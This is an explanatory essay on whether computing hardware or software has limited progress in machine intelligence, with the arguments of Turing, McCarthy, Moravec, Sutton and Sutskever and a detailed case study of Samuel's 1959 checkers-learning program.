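# Is hardware or software the bottleneck for machine intelligence?

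## What it means to say that hardware or software is the bottleneck

An artificial intelligence system needs computing hardware and software that makes the hardware useful. Since the 1950s, researchers have disagreed about which one holds machine intelligence back. Some think that computers are already fast enough, and may have been for decades, but that people do not yet know how to program them. Others think that progress has come mainly from more computing power and less from better methods.

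In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues define hardware advances as improvements in the quality or quantity of the chips that developers use, and software advances as improvements in data, algorithms, code or research processes. Data fits awkwardly on the software side, and Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) lists it as a separate driver of progress alongside algorithms and computing power. Under the two-part division, a company that buys better textbooks to train its system on has made a software advance, even if its algorithms and code stay the same.

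### Counting computation

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, where one operation is roughly one addition or multiplication. Speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of operations per second. The H100, a chip that Nvidia sells for AI work, has a peak speed close to 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Training runs stay well below this peak because parts of the chip sit idle while data moves through memory or an earlier calculation finishes. Utilisation is the share of peak FLOP/s that does useful work for the model, and the study puts it between 20% and 60% for training language models.

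Training compute is the computation a developer uses once to produce a model, by adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside it) until it predicts its training data well. Inference compute is the computation the model uses each time somebody runs it. By convention, the training figure covers only the final run. Epoch AI follows this convention because developers seldom publish how much compute they used on experiments and failed attempts. That compute matters a great deal to whether existing machines could *find* a better program.

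For a language model there is a convenient rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the rule C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training text. For each token, the forward pass does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as much compute, or 4N FLOP, which brings the total to 6N per token. The rule in this form suits dense models, which use every parameter on every token. For mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parts at a time, N is the number of active parameters.

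Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues find that the rule's estimate differs by only about 6% from a detailed count that allows for the length of the training texts. Meta used 16,384 H100 chips. Assuming 40% utilisation, the chips together deliver about 6.6 × 10^18 useful FLOP/s, and the run takes about 67 days.

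Running the finished model needs only the forward pass, which takes about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token. Training therefore used as much computing power as generating 47 trillion tokens. Developers can now improve performance on hard problems by using more computing power either in training or when the model runs. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes "inference-time scaling", in which a model uses more computing power to work through intermediate steps before it answers.

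### From compute to performance

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, its data and its training compute. When the developer divides each budget sensibly between size and data, a version with compute alone will do:

L = E + a / C^α

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. E is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The constants a and α come from the fit, and α sets how fast the loss falls toward E as compute grows. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used this form for their own small models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the rest.

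Suppose such a law holds with made-up values of E = 1.9, α = 0.05 and a present loss of 2.9. Ten times the compute brings the loss down to about 2.79, and a hundred times to about 2.69. Halving the removable part of the loss, from 1.0 to 0.5, takes about a million times the compute. The improvement is dependable but takes a great deal of compute, which is why a method that gets more out of each operation can be so valuable.

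Algorithmic progress means getting the same performance from less compute. Its usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain. If method A reaches some result with compute C, and method B matches it with compute C / f(C), then f(C) is B's compute-equivalent gain over A. For example, if A needs 10^24 FLOP and B needs 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, the gain is 4.

An earlier version works in the opposite direction. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) takes an enhanced model trained with compute C and estimates how much training compute, C′, an unenhanced model would need to do as well. The gain is C′/C. Five points on a mathematics test and five points on a reading test are hard to compare, so the paper uses training compute as a common unit because it tracks general capability well. However, an enhancement with a gain of 5 on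 one benchmark may do nothing on others, while five times the training compute tends to help on most tasks. The gain also leaves out any extra compute used at inference. Davidson and colleagues estimate that asking a model to reason step by step is worth more than 9 times the training compute on many benchmarks, but each answer then takes about ten times as much compute to produce.

The gain is written as f(C) because it can change with the amount of compute. A gain that does so is called scale-dependent. For example, a new method might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 10 at 10^18 FLOP and by a factor of 100 at 10^24 FLOP. In the formula above, a constant gain does not change α, while a gain that grows steadily with scale increases it. Experiments are needed to determine whether real gains behave like this.

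Data efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from a given amount of data, is also separate from how fully it uses its hardware. A model can run its chips near capacity and still need far more text than one trained with a better method.

### Substitutes and joint requirements

A bottleneck is the input whose increase would raise performance most. This definition also needs a standard for what counts as an equal increase, such as doubling each input or spending an extra million dollars on each.

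If an algorithm's gain is constant, adopting it has the same effect as multiplying the number of chips. Performance then depends on algorithm quality times compute (A × C), which researchers call effective compute. If A is 2 and C is 50, the product is 100, and doubling either one raises it to 200. There is no bottleneck on the equal-proportions test, while on the equal-money test the bottleneck is whichever input is cheaper to double. The two inputs substitute for each other, so a group with algorithms a thousand times worse than its rival's can catch up completely with a thousand times the compute.

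Now suppose that performance equals the smaller of the two numbers. With A at 2 and C at 50, performance is 2. Even a millionfold increase in compute changes nothing, just as a faster computer doesn't enable a spreadsheet program to interpret its figures. Doubling A raises performance to 4, and software stays the bottleneck until A reaches 50. After that, better software doesn't help without more compute, just as even the best language model is no use on a pocket calculator.

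Economists describe the range between these cases with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, set out the scale: above 1 the inputs are substitutes, below 1 they are complements, and at 0 they are perfect complements, which is the smaller-of-the-two rule. The product A × C has an elasticity of exactly 1, on the border. Values between 0 and 1 are less strict than the smaller-of-the-two rule, but they still limit how much output can grow when only one input increases. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, inputs of 2 and 50 combine to about 3.8. Doubling the 2 raises the total to 7.4, but doubling the 50 adds less than 0.1, and no further increase in the 50 alone can raise the total above 4.

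Whether hardware or software is the bottleneck can depend on which inputs are being compared. Whitfill and Wu study how researchers' labour and the compute for their experiments combine to produce better algorithms. This happens one stage before algorithms and compute combine to produce performance. Compute might substitute freely for good algorithms when a developer trains a model, while the search for those algorithms stalls without enough compute to test them.

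Joint requirements also occur within software. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI systems that do AI research and separates two kinds of improvement: the share of research tasks the systems can do at all, and how much work they do per unit of compute. In the model, the slower of the two eventually determines the rate of progress. Tadepalli argues for separating them because quantity does not always replace quality. A standard growth model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and Tadepalli finds that implausible.

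### Four claims that people run together

"The hardware is sufficient" can mean at least four things. The running claim is that existing machines could run a program with human-level intelligence if we had one. The training claim is that existing machines could produce such a program through training or search. The waste claim is that present algorithms waste most of the compute they use. The marginal claim is that new ideas would now improve performance more than new chips would.

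Running a program at a useful pace requires enough memory and enough speed, measured in FLOP/s. Training one requires a total amount of computation, measured in FLOP, which a slow machine can reach only over a long time. Sixteen H100 chips, for example, can hold Llama 3.1 405B in memory, and even at 5% utilisation they could generate nearly a thousand tokens a second across many conversations. Training the model from scratch on them would take almost 190 years at 40% utilisation. Their owner therefore has enough hardware to run Llama but not to train it. The reverse is rare, because training a model includes running it.

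Finding a program can take far more compute than the training run that finally succeeds. If the successful run takes 10^22 FLOP but follows ten thousand failed runs of the same size, the whole search takes about 10^26 FLOP. A claim that existing machines could train a human-level system therefore needs to specify what the researchers know when they start.

The running claim has a similar gap. *taboo compute overhang*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that "sufficient hardware exists" means almost nothing unless it specifies how good the algorithms are, because arbitrarily good ones would need very little hardware. A reply defends a narrower version, that researchers may be one or a few easy insights away from needing much less compute. This version is vague, because nobody can say in advance how easy an undiscovered insight is, but it is a factual claim that could turn out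 wrong. It is also much stronger than the claim that some possible program for machine intelligence would run on a present-day machine.

Wasted compute does not show that machines are fast enough, either. Suppose the best possible human-level program needs 10^15 FLOP/s, present methods would need 10^17, and the largest machine runs at 10^12. Present methods would waste 99% of their compute, but the machine would still be a thousand times too slow for the best program. Low utilisation can explain only part of such waste. A run at 40% utilisation would be 2.5 times faster at full utilisation, and any larger saving would have to come from a method that needs fewer operations.

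The marginal claim depends on prices. Present methods might waste 99% of their compute, but improvements could be so hard to find that a year's budget would raise efficiency by a factor of only 1.2, while the same money would double the number of chips. Chips would then be the better purchase despite the waste. Conversely, chip factories might be sold out for the year when algorithms are already close to the best possible and can save only a further 10% of compute. Ideas would then add more than chips, even though there is hardly any waste to remove.

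A well-known forecast shows how easy it is to move from one of these claims to another. Anders Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) describes a "hardware argument" that several futurists have used: Moore's law, the long-run fall in the cost of computing, will deliver cheap processors of human-level power by about 2040, and human-level AI will follow within 30 years. The first step supports at most the running claim. The second assumes that someone will find the program once the machines exist, and critics usually attack that assumption.

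### Hardware overhang

*Hardware overhang* (2018), a reference page by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time the software for them does. Suppose a developer owns 10^19 FLOP/s of chips. If the first powerful program needs all of it, the developer can run one copy. If the program instead arrives years later and needs only 10^15 FLOP/s, the developer can run ten thousand copies on the first day. Economists have tried to model how this would affect the speed of later progress.

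Sandberg derives the overhang from whether the necessary hardware or software arrives first. If hardware is the limit, the first human-level system should appear on roughly the largest machine a project can afford, leaving little computing power to run copies. If software is the limit, hardware keeps improving past the necessary level while researchers look for the missing ideas.

That reasoning assumes that the compute needed to run the system determines when it arrives. If training compute determines this instead, an overhang can follow even though hardware was the limit all along, because the chips used for training can run copies of the system once training ends. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on ifanyonebuildsit.com, makes this point. At 5% utilisation, the 16,384 chips Meta used to train Llama could generate about a million tokens a second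 with the finished model, enough for a hundred thousand copies at ten tokens a second each. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if systems with expert-level research ability need about as much compute to run as today's do.

Many people use the term more loosely. *Computing Overhang*, a LessWrong reference entry, applies it to any situation where new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than before. The post *taboo compute overhang* reports that the writer's friends, when asked what "hardware overhang" meant, most often said that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post also suggests another meaning, that developers could quickly scale up their largest training runs. The LessWrong entry's meaning is close to the waste claim. The friends'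 answer is either the running claim or the training claim, depending on whether they meant enough hardware to run human-level AI or to train it. Neither meaning implies that many copies could run as soon as the software arrives, which the AI Impacts definition requires.

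## Arguments from researchers, from Turing to the present

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) considered whether a computer could converse in writing well enough for an interrogator to take it for a person, a test he called the imitation game. He thought the problem was mainly one of programming. Engineers would have to improve their machines too, but he thought they were unlikely to fall short. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments that a machine would succeed, and said the only satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and trying it.

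Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ran from 10^10 to 10^15 bits, and Turing favoured the low end. He believed that people use only a very small fraction of it for the higher kinds of thinking and most of the rest for keeping visual impressions. He would have been surprised if playing the imitation game took more than 10^9 bits, at least against a blind man. That is 125 megabytes, or half the capacity he gave for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. A store of 10^7 bits was practicable in 1950, so by his figures memory might have to grow a hundredfold. Llama 3.1 405B, at 16 bits per parameter, takes up about 6.5 × 10^12 bits, thousands of times his estimate, though nobody knows how small a program could do the same job.

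Turing was more confident about speed, but his argument was weaker. The parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, so he thought machines probably did not need to become faster at all. But he was comparing individual parts. Tens of billions of nerve cells work at the same time, while a computer of 1950 carried out its steps one after another.

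Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. He estimated that at this rate sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the program, roughly 10^9 digits, if they threw nothing away. He wanted a quicker method, and suggested that programmers write a simple child's mind instead of an adult one, then give it about as much teaching as a human child needs. They would try one child machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, but expected it to go faster because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a remedy. He had taught one such machine a few things, but thought his teaching method too unorthodox to call the experiment a success. He didn't estimate how much computation the whole search would take, so his figures bear on the running claim and hardly at all on the training claim.

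Five years later, in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues (1955) applied for money to hold a summer workshop and gave artificial intelligence its name. They granted that computers might lack the speed and memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions. Even so, they wrote, "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity" but people's inability to write programs that took full advantage of the machines they had.

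In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, an introduction for lay readers, John McCarthy (2007) gave his opinion that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough, "if only we knew how to program them". A large computer in an AI laboratory of the mid-1970s carried out about a million instructions a second. One H100 chip has a peak speed about a billion times higher, if an instruction counts the same as a floating-point operation. McCarthy noted that some people thought much faster computers were necessary as well as new ideas. He was more confident about the need for new ideas, and reported that most AI researchers believed the field needed fundamentally new ones, so nobody could predict when human-level intelligence would arrive.

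### Heavy computation as a sign of missing understanding

McCarthy supported his opinion by observing that programs had plenty of speed and memory, but only the abilities their designers understood well enough to program. Programs had some abilities that children develop only as teenagers, but still lacked some that two-year-olds have.

McCarthy also argued, more generally, that whenever people do better than computers at a task, or computers need a lot of computation to do as well as people, this shows that the designers do not understand how to do the task efficiently. His reasoning seems to be that people do the task with the computation a brain supplies, so an efficient procedure exists, and a program that needs far more computation must be using a different one. Its designers would have used the efficient procedure if they had known it, so the extra hardware makes up for their lack of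 knowledge. His example was chess, where he thought programs compensated for a missing mechanism with thousands of times as much computation as a human player uses, or many millions of times in the case of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

The argument depends on knowing how much computation the person uses. A chess player is aware of considering a few moves but not of the work of recognising which moves deserve attention. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) estimated that Deep Blue had about a thirtieth of the brain's computing power. His estimate is rough, but if it is close, Deep Blue won with less computing power than Kasparov's brain had, and chess no longer illustrates McCarthy's point.

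Even where a program clearly uses more computation than a brain, the argument supports only the claim that the program wastes computation. A procedure as efficient as the brain's might still need far more than a million instructions a second.

The board game Go is a good test because McCarthy said in advance what Go programs lacked. They still played very badly in 2007. He thought a player has to divide a position mentally into smaller ones, analyse each separately and then analyse how they interact. Chess programs managed without this mechanism because they could do so much computation. He called the failure at Go a scandalous weakness and expected researchers to overcome it sooner or later.

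They did so within nine years, in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. Its designers trained neural networks to suggest promising moves and to estimate which side was winning, partly by having the program play against itself, and used the networks to guide a search through possible continuations. They did not program it to divide the board into smaller positions. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, gives a similar account of computer Go in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He writes that researchers first made enormous efforts to avoid search by using human knowledge of the game, and that those efforts proved irrelevant or worse once others applied search effectively at scale and let programs learn through self-play how good a position is.

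McCarthy was therefore right that the weakness would be overcome, but wrong about how. AlphaGo's networks may have learned something like his division into smaller positions, but if so, they learned it through training, without a designer having to understand it first. AlphaGo does not refute his recurring claim. It used a great deal of computation, so by his standard its designers still did not understand Go, and a program that plays as well on an old computer may exist. But no success that relies on heavy computation could refute the claim, so it offers little guidance about where to put effort. In 2007, advice to find the mechanism first would have misdirected researchers.

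### Moravec and raw power

Hans Moravec argued the opposite while he was a graduate student at Stanford, where McCarthy directed the AI laboratory. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) argued that the computers in AI laboratories were about a million times too weak and that the shortage was distorting the whole field. He compared the problem to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible long before people managed it, much as animals show that intelligence is possible. Inventors with weak engines struggled, but with enough power even a shingle will fly. Engineers refined the wing after some experience with bad aeroplanes.

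The analogy rests on an argument about how much work design takes. To find the best arrangement of a set of components, a designer usually has to examine a number of possibilities that grows exponentially with the number of components. Building in stages, from small assemblies to larger ones, is much quicker, but the result tends to use more components and be less efficient. Moravec saw the same trade-off in programming. A good program in Lisp, the language that many AI researchers used, was easier to write than efficient machine code, but running it through an interpreter took ten to a hundred times as much computing power. Fast machines thus save human effort, because researchers can try out a wasteful method, compare it with its rivals and improve it, without first having to look for an efficient method that may not exist.

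Moravec presumed that physics allows machines that are equivalent to human beings and vastly smaller and more efficient, but he thought that looking for them directly was a slow approach.

A reply, *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence" by Hans Moravec* (1976), followed within three weeks. It is unsigned, but the file carries McCarthy's initials and the opinions match his. The writer saw no guarantee that the ideas then current would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and thought that present computers could achieve it if programmed well enough. The writer then conceded that the shortest path to artificial intelligence "may well include the million-fold increase" that Moravec wanted. This is consistent with the claim that present computers could be sufficient, and on this point the two men were closer than their slogans suggest.

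They did disagree about whether anyone knew how to use the power. Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were known and merely impractical. The reply calls this "simply false" and argues against it using his own figures. By his account, a PDP-10, a common computer in AI laboratories, needed 160 seconds to apply one simple operation to an image of a million pixels, and human vision applied about a thousand such operations to each image. The PDP-10 should then be able to process an image completely in 160,000 seconds, just under two days, and a newer model, the KL-10, in about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times as much computer time as the PDP-10 would need. If he lacked only speed, he should have been able to demonstrate the solution running slowly.

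This is a strong objection. A slow computer running the right program still gets the answer eventually, so if nobody can produce the answer even slowly, nobody has the program. But Moravec's argument about design still holds. On this reading, slow machines delayed the search for programs, because researchers find the right program by trying many wrong ones, and at two days per image they cannot try many.

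Moravec himself reported that AI's results were still "embarrassingly sparse" even though computers had improved tenfold every five years. If computing power drives progress, the results should have improved too. He offered an explanation two decades later. *The big freeze*, a figure from his book *Robot* (Moravec, 1998), shows that the power available to individual AI programs stayed close to one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) from 1960 to 1990. As funding fell, laboratories bought cheaper computers and more of them, so each program gained almost no computing power. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year and reached several hundred MIPS by 1998.

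Moravec's other paper of that year compares what programs could do with the speed of the computers they ran on. Vision programs could track a white line at 1 MIPS and follow a road at 100 MIPS. When computers ran at 10 MIPS, programs read printed text using hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Programs that learned unusual typefaces from examples appeared once computers passed 100 MIPS. Moravec concluded that learning would matter more as machines grew, because programmers could no longer adjust so many parameters by hand.

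The economist Robin Hanson questioned both Moravec's claim that the computing power available to AI researchers had stood still and the examples Moravec used. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), he asked whose computer limited progress. If it was the typical researcher's, funders could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it was the best computer that any AI researcher could use, Moravec needed to show that its power had stood still too. Hanson also pointed out that the examples came from fields like chess, image analysis and speech recognition, which many AI researchers had avoided because they thought processor speed limited progress there. Those researchers had chosen problems where they believed the limit was how much knowledge a program contained, so a correlation between speed and performance in the fields they avoided is weak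 evidence about the problems they chose.

Moravec replied that AI researchers never had the money for supercomputers, and that McCarthy and others had taught generations of students that they did not need them. If so, the belief that hardware was sufficient helped cause the freeze, and the poor results of those decades are weak evidence for that belief.

Moravec then worked through Hanson's idea of pooling money. Suppose that 1,000 researchers each have an ordinary 100-MIPS computer, that human-level AI needs 10^8 MIPS, and that the cost of computing halves every year. Their computers become fast enough in year 20. If ten researchers share the whole budget instead, theirs are fast enough in year 14. Moravec did not expect the ten to succeed by then, because they could not do enough trial and error. He also accepted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got an enormous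 amount of computing power. By 1998, then, he was claiming that computing power limited the pace of progress under the conditions of the time, but he still treated researchers' work as necessary.

Much of the dispute arises because the two sides had different parts of intelligence in mind. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec grants that the case for hardware being sufficient "can seem plausible for reasoning" but calls it preposterous for sensing, because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second. Turing had limited his memory estimate to a game against a blind man, and the 1976 reply to Moravec makes its claim about intelligence confidently but adds "perhaps" for vision. The difference between reasoning and sensing also accounts for McCarthy's observation about teenagers and two-year-olds. A two-year-old can see, grasp things and walk around a room, and if Moravec is right,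 these abilities take far more computation than the algebra children learn later. Slow hardware would then produce the same pattern that McCarthy attributed to missing ideas.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton's essay extends the argument for computing power to seventy years of AI research. He argues that general methods that use computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers usually work as if the computation available to them were fixed, which would make building in human knowledge one of the only ways to improve a system. This knowledge does help at first. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available, and the built-in knowledge tends to make the system worse at using it.

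Besides chess and Go, Sutton cites speech recognition and computer vision. In the 1970s, the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Many entries relied on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to hidden Markov models, which did much more computation. These models treat speech as the output of a chain of unseen states and use statistics to work out the most likely chain. In vision, early programs looked for edges and simple solid shapes. Modern neural networks use little more than convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image, and they perform much better.

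But hidden Markov models, convolution and learning through self-play were all ideas. A faster computer would not have turned a program of hand-written rules about speech sounds into a statistical one. Sutton's history also fits the opposite conclusion, that computing power piled up for years until somebody thought of a way to use it. He comes close to saying this himself when he writes that massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use".

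Sutton could accept the point without giving up his lesson. His lesson leaves room for new ideas, but he wants researchers to build in only what he calls meta-methods, which discover the complicated facts about the world for themselves. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. There are few such ideas, and a single one can work for chess, Go, speech and vision, whereas hand-built knowledge of chess is no use for speech. Once researchers have a method of this kind, the amount of computation available determines how far it takes them. On this reading, the essay is mostly about which software to write when hardware is getting cheaper. If hardware stopped getting cheaper, Sutton's reasoning would favour human knowledge again.

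His evidence, though, comes from four fields in which methods that used a lot of computation won, and he does not discuss general methods that had plenty of computation and still failed. Without those cases, nobody can tell how much of the success came from computation and how much from the choice of method. The essay still makes a good case that hand-built knowledge loses in the long run.

Turing's 1950 plan is hard to classify as an argument for either hardware or software as the bottleneck. He hoped that a child's brain contains "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that programmers could write a small program and teach it the rest. Sutton recommends something similar, but Turing was trying to solve a programming problem. McCarthy also expected that people would eventually make a learning child machine work. He thought that the programs of 2007 could not yet learn much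 by reading because they did not understand language well enough. Language models have since learned a great deal from text, using far more computation than any computer of the 1970s could have provided, but it remains unclear whether a better method could have achieved this with much less.

### Calls for new ideas after years of scaling

Some of the people who did most to scale AI systems now say that the field needs new ideas. Ilya Sutskever co-wrote the paper on AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped to start the deep learning boom in 2012. He co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist until 2024 and then founded Safe Superintelligence. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that recent history divides roughly into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025 and a new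 age of research from 2026. The Decoder (2025) reported that he thinks models need to learn more efficiently, as humans do, and that making them larger will not be enough to give them that ability.

Sutskever later clarified that he expected current methods to keep improving as developers scaled them up, but that "something important" would still be missing. His is therefore a limited claim about one weakness, data efficiency. It does not imply that chips have stopped being useful, or that the computers of 1977 were fast enough.

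Yann LeCun, who pioneered convolutional networks, has long argued that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence however much developers scale them, and that researchers need systems that learn how the physical world behaves.

Scaled systems improved rapidly during 2026. This counts against anyone who predicted a standstill, but not against Sutskever, who had predicted continued improvement. It weakens LeCun's claim less than one might expect, because he can accept any particular result and still deny that the method will ever cover everything people can do. The gains can't be clearly credited to hardware either. While spending more on chips, developers also changed how they trained models and how long they let them work on each answer, so the results don't show what the chips would have achieved with the methods of 2020.

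Sutskever also argues that researchers first demonstrated landmark ideas on few chips. He and his co-authors trained AlexNet on two graphics processors. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was first trained in 2017 on a single machine with eight graphics processors. These examples are good evidence that a promising idea does not need the world's largest computer. But in 2012 AlexNet's two processors had a combined peak speed of about three trillion operations a second. That was more than a million times the speed of a PDP-10, and a larger increase than Moravec had asked for. The examples also leave out ideas that worked on a few chips but failed to scale, and those that looked useless until somebody tried them on many.

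Sutskever spent years close to some of the largest training runs and saw the effects of extra compute, so his opinion that more scaling would leave a certain weakness in place deserves real weight. Researchers with that kind of experience are less reliable on dates and on quantities that nobody has measured. Moravec, who knew the hardware of his day very well, expected in 1976 that a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a human brain within ten years. In 1998 he expected the necessary hardware in cheap machines in the 2020s.

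Researchers' interests can also influence what they say about the bottleneck. Moravec suspected that his colleagues kept quiet about the need for more computing power because they feared that funders would think AI impractical. Sutskever runs what he calls an "age of research company", which has raised $3 billion, much less than the largest developers spend on computing. It would benefit if ideas now mattered more than chips. Either man could still be right, but agreement among people with similar interests is weaker evidence than it seems.

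An argument about a missing idea is especially hard to check before somebody has the idea, because the idea might cut the compute that a human-level system needs by a factor of a million, or it might work only on machines larger than any that exist. Sutskever says he has ideas about how models could learn as efficiently as people do but can no longer discuss such things freely, so outsiders cannot check how much compute his ideas would need.

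## A historical comparison: Samuel's checkers player and modern systems

In 1959 Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, published *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, which describes a program that learned to play checkers (draughts), partly by playing against itself. Strong game-playing programs still learn this way, but the largest AI systems now train with about 10^18 times as much computation as his program had. Because Samuel described both his methods and his machine in detail, we can ask whether the methods or the machine held the program back.

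Samuel thought that computers already had enough speed and storage for machine learning, but that "our knowledge of the basic principles of these techniques is still rudimentary". In the same introduction, he said that neural networks should lead to general-purpose learning machines. He decided against them because the networks that engineers could build or simulate were far smaller than those of animals. So he blamed software for the slow progress of narrow learning programs, but thought that hardware was a long way from supporting general ones.

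### How the program chose a move

Samuel estimated that exploring every path through a game of checkers would involve about 10^40 choices of moves. Even at three choices per nanosecond, this would take 10^21 centuries. His program looked only a few moves ahead and estimated how good the resulting positions were.

Samuel's program chose its moves using a procedure called minimax. It listed its own legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, and its own answers to those. It scored the final positions and worked backwards, assuming that it would choose the highest score on its own turns and that the opponent would choose the lowest. Suppose that after move A the opponent can choose between positions worth 8 and −5, and after move B between positions worth 2 and 3. Move A could lead to the best position, but the opponent would choose −5, so the program plays B, where the worst outcome is 2.

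The program normally looked at least three moves ahead, counting each side's turn as one move. A score means little in the middle of an exchange of pieces, so the program searched further when a capture was pending. It stopped at 20 moves, when it ran out of memory for the search.

The score came from what Samuel called a scoring polynomial:

S = P + w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + w₁₆t₁₆

P is the advantage in pieces, with three ordinary men worth two kings. Each t measures some other feature of the position, such as how many squares a side can move to or how many kings it has in the centre, and each w is the weight of that feature. Samuel supplied a pool of 38 terms, and the program used 16 at a time. He fixed the piece advantage term himself because it defined the program's goal. If its sign had been reversed, the program would have learned to lose its pieces.

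Samuel ran the program on an IBM 704, a large vacuum-tube computer, and usually allowed it about 30 seconds a move. The 704 took 2.6 milliseconds to find the available moves in a position, 1.5 to make one of them and 7.5 to score the resulting position with 16 terms. If it did all three for every position, it could examine about 2,600 positions in 30 seconds. The instructions, tables and working space took up about 10,000 words of 36 bits, or 45 kilobytes, not counting the positions the program stored for later use.

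### Two ways of learning

In rote learning, the program saved the positions it met in play, each with the score its search had produced. If a later search reached a saved position at its third move, the saved score already reflected three further moves, so the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. It could save the new score too, and later searches could build on that.

After much play, the program's tape held about 53,000 positions. The program played the opening very well and recognised most won and lost endings many moves in advance, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel rated it a rather better-than-average novice. He estimated that significantly improving the middle game would take at least 20 times as many positions, or about four million words, but he thought the program could make effective use of only about one million on the 704. Collecting the positions would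 also have taken an inordinate amount of machine time, although he guessed that a checkers master spends even longer learning the game. Hardware clearly limited this method, but Samuel had another that could avoid the limit because it did not need to store so many positions.

In what Samuel called learning by generalisation, the program adjusted the weights in its scoring polynomial instead of saving positions. Two copies of the program, Alpha and Beta, played each other. Alpha could change its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same ones for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. When Alpha lost, it received a black mark, and after three of these the program set the weight of Alpha's leading term to zero, which was meant to help if Alpha had stopped improving.

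Alpha learned by comparing two scores. The first was the direct score of a position, which the polynomial gave without looking ahead. The second was the backed-up score from the search Alpha made on its next turn. Samuel called the difference delta. If the direct score was 3 and the later backed-up score was 7, delta was 4. The polynomial had probably scored the position too low, so the terms that had counted in Alpha's favour needed more weight. The program kept a running correlation between the sign of each term and the sign of delta, and used these correlations to set the weights. When a term repeatedly had the weakest correlation, the program replaced it with another from the pool.

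Both scores came from the same polynomial, so the program had no independent check on its evaluations. It could still learn because a score that looks several moves ahead depends less on the quality of the polynomial, since the search has already played out some of the consequences. The search score therefore served as the training target, and more computation would have made it a better one. The fixed piece-advantage term prevented a trivial solution in which the program based its score on something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board, and delta was always zero.

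In the first series of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. Its play improved quickly but erratically, and some fairly good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable". Samuel then corrected several faults. For example, bad moves by the opponent had led the program to overrate its position, so he made it change its weights less when delta was positive. In the next 28 games, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. The two results are not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error stopped Beta from taking over Alpha's weights for part of the second series. The program now played a good middle game but a weak opening, and it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner.

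Samuel concluded that a computer could learn to play better than the person who programmed it in 8 or 10 hours of machine play.

### How strong it really was

That was a modest standard, since Samuel did not consider himself a very good player, but the program soon gained a reputation for playing far better than that. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's foremost players. Jonathan Schaeffer, who later wrote a much stronger checkers program called Chinook, corrected this description in *One Jump Ahead* (1997, quoted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*). Nealey did not win the Connecticut title until 1966, and no recognised master had ever won that title.

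Schaeffer also used Chinook to check the game. The position was a draw until Nealey's sixteenth move, which gave Samuel's program a free king. In 1995 Chinook needed to search only eleven moves ahead to find that this move led to a forced loss. Samuel's program later blundered and gave Nealey a chance to draw, which he missed.

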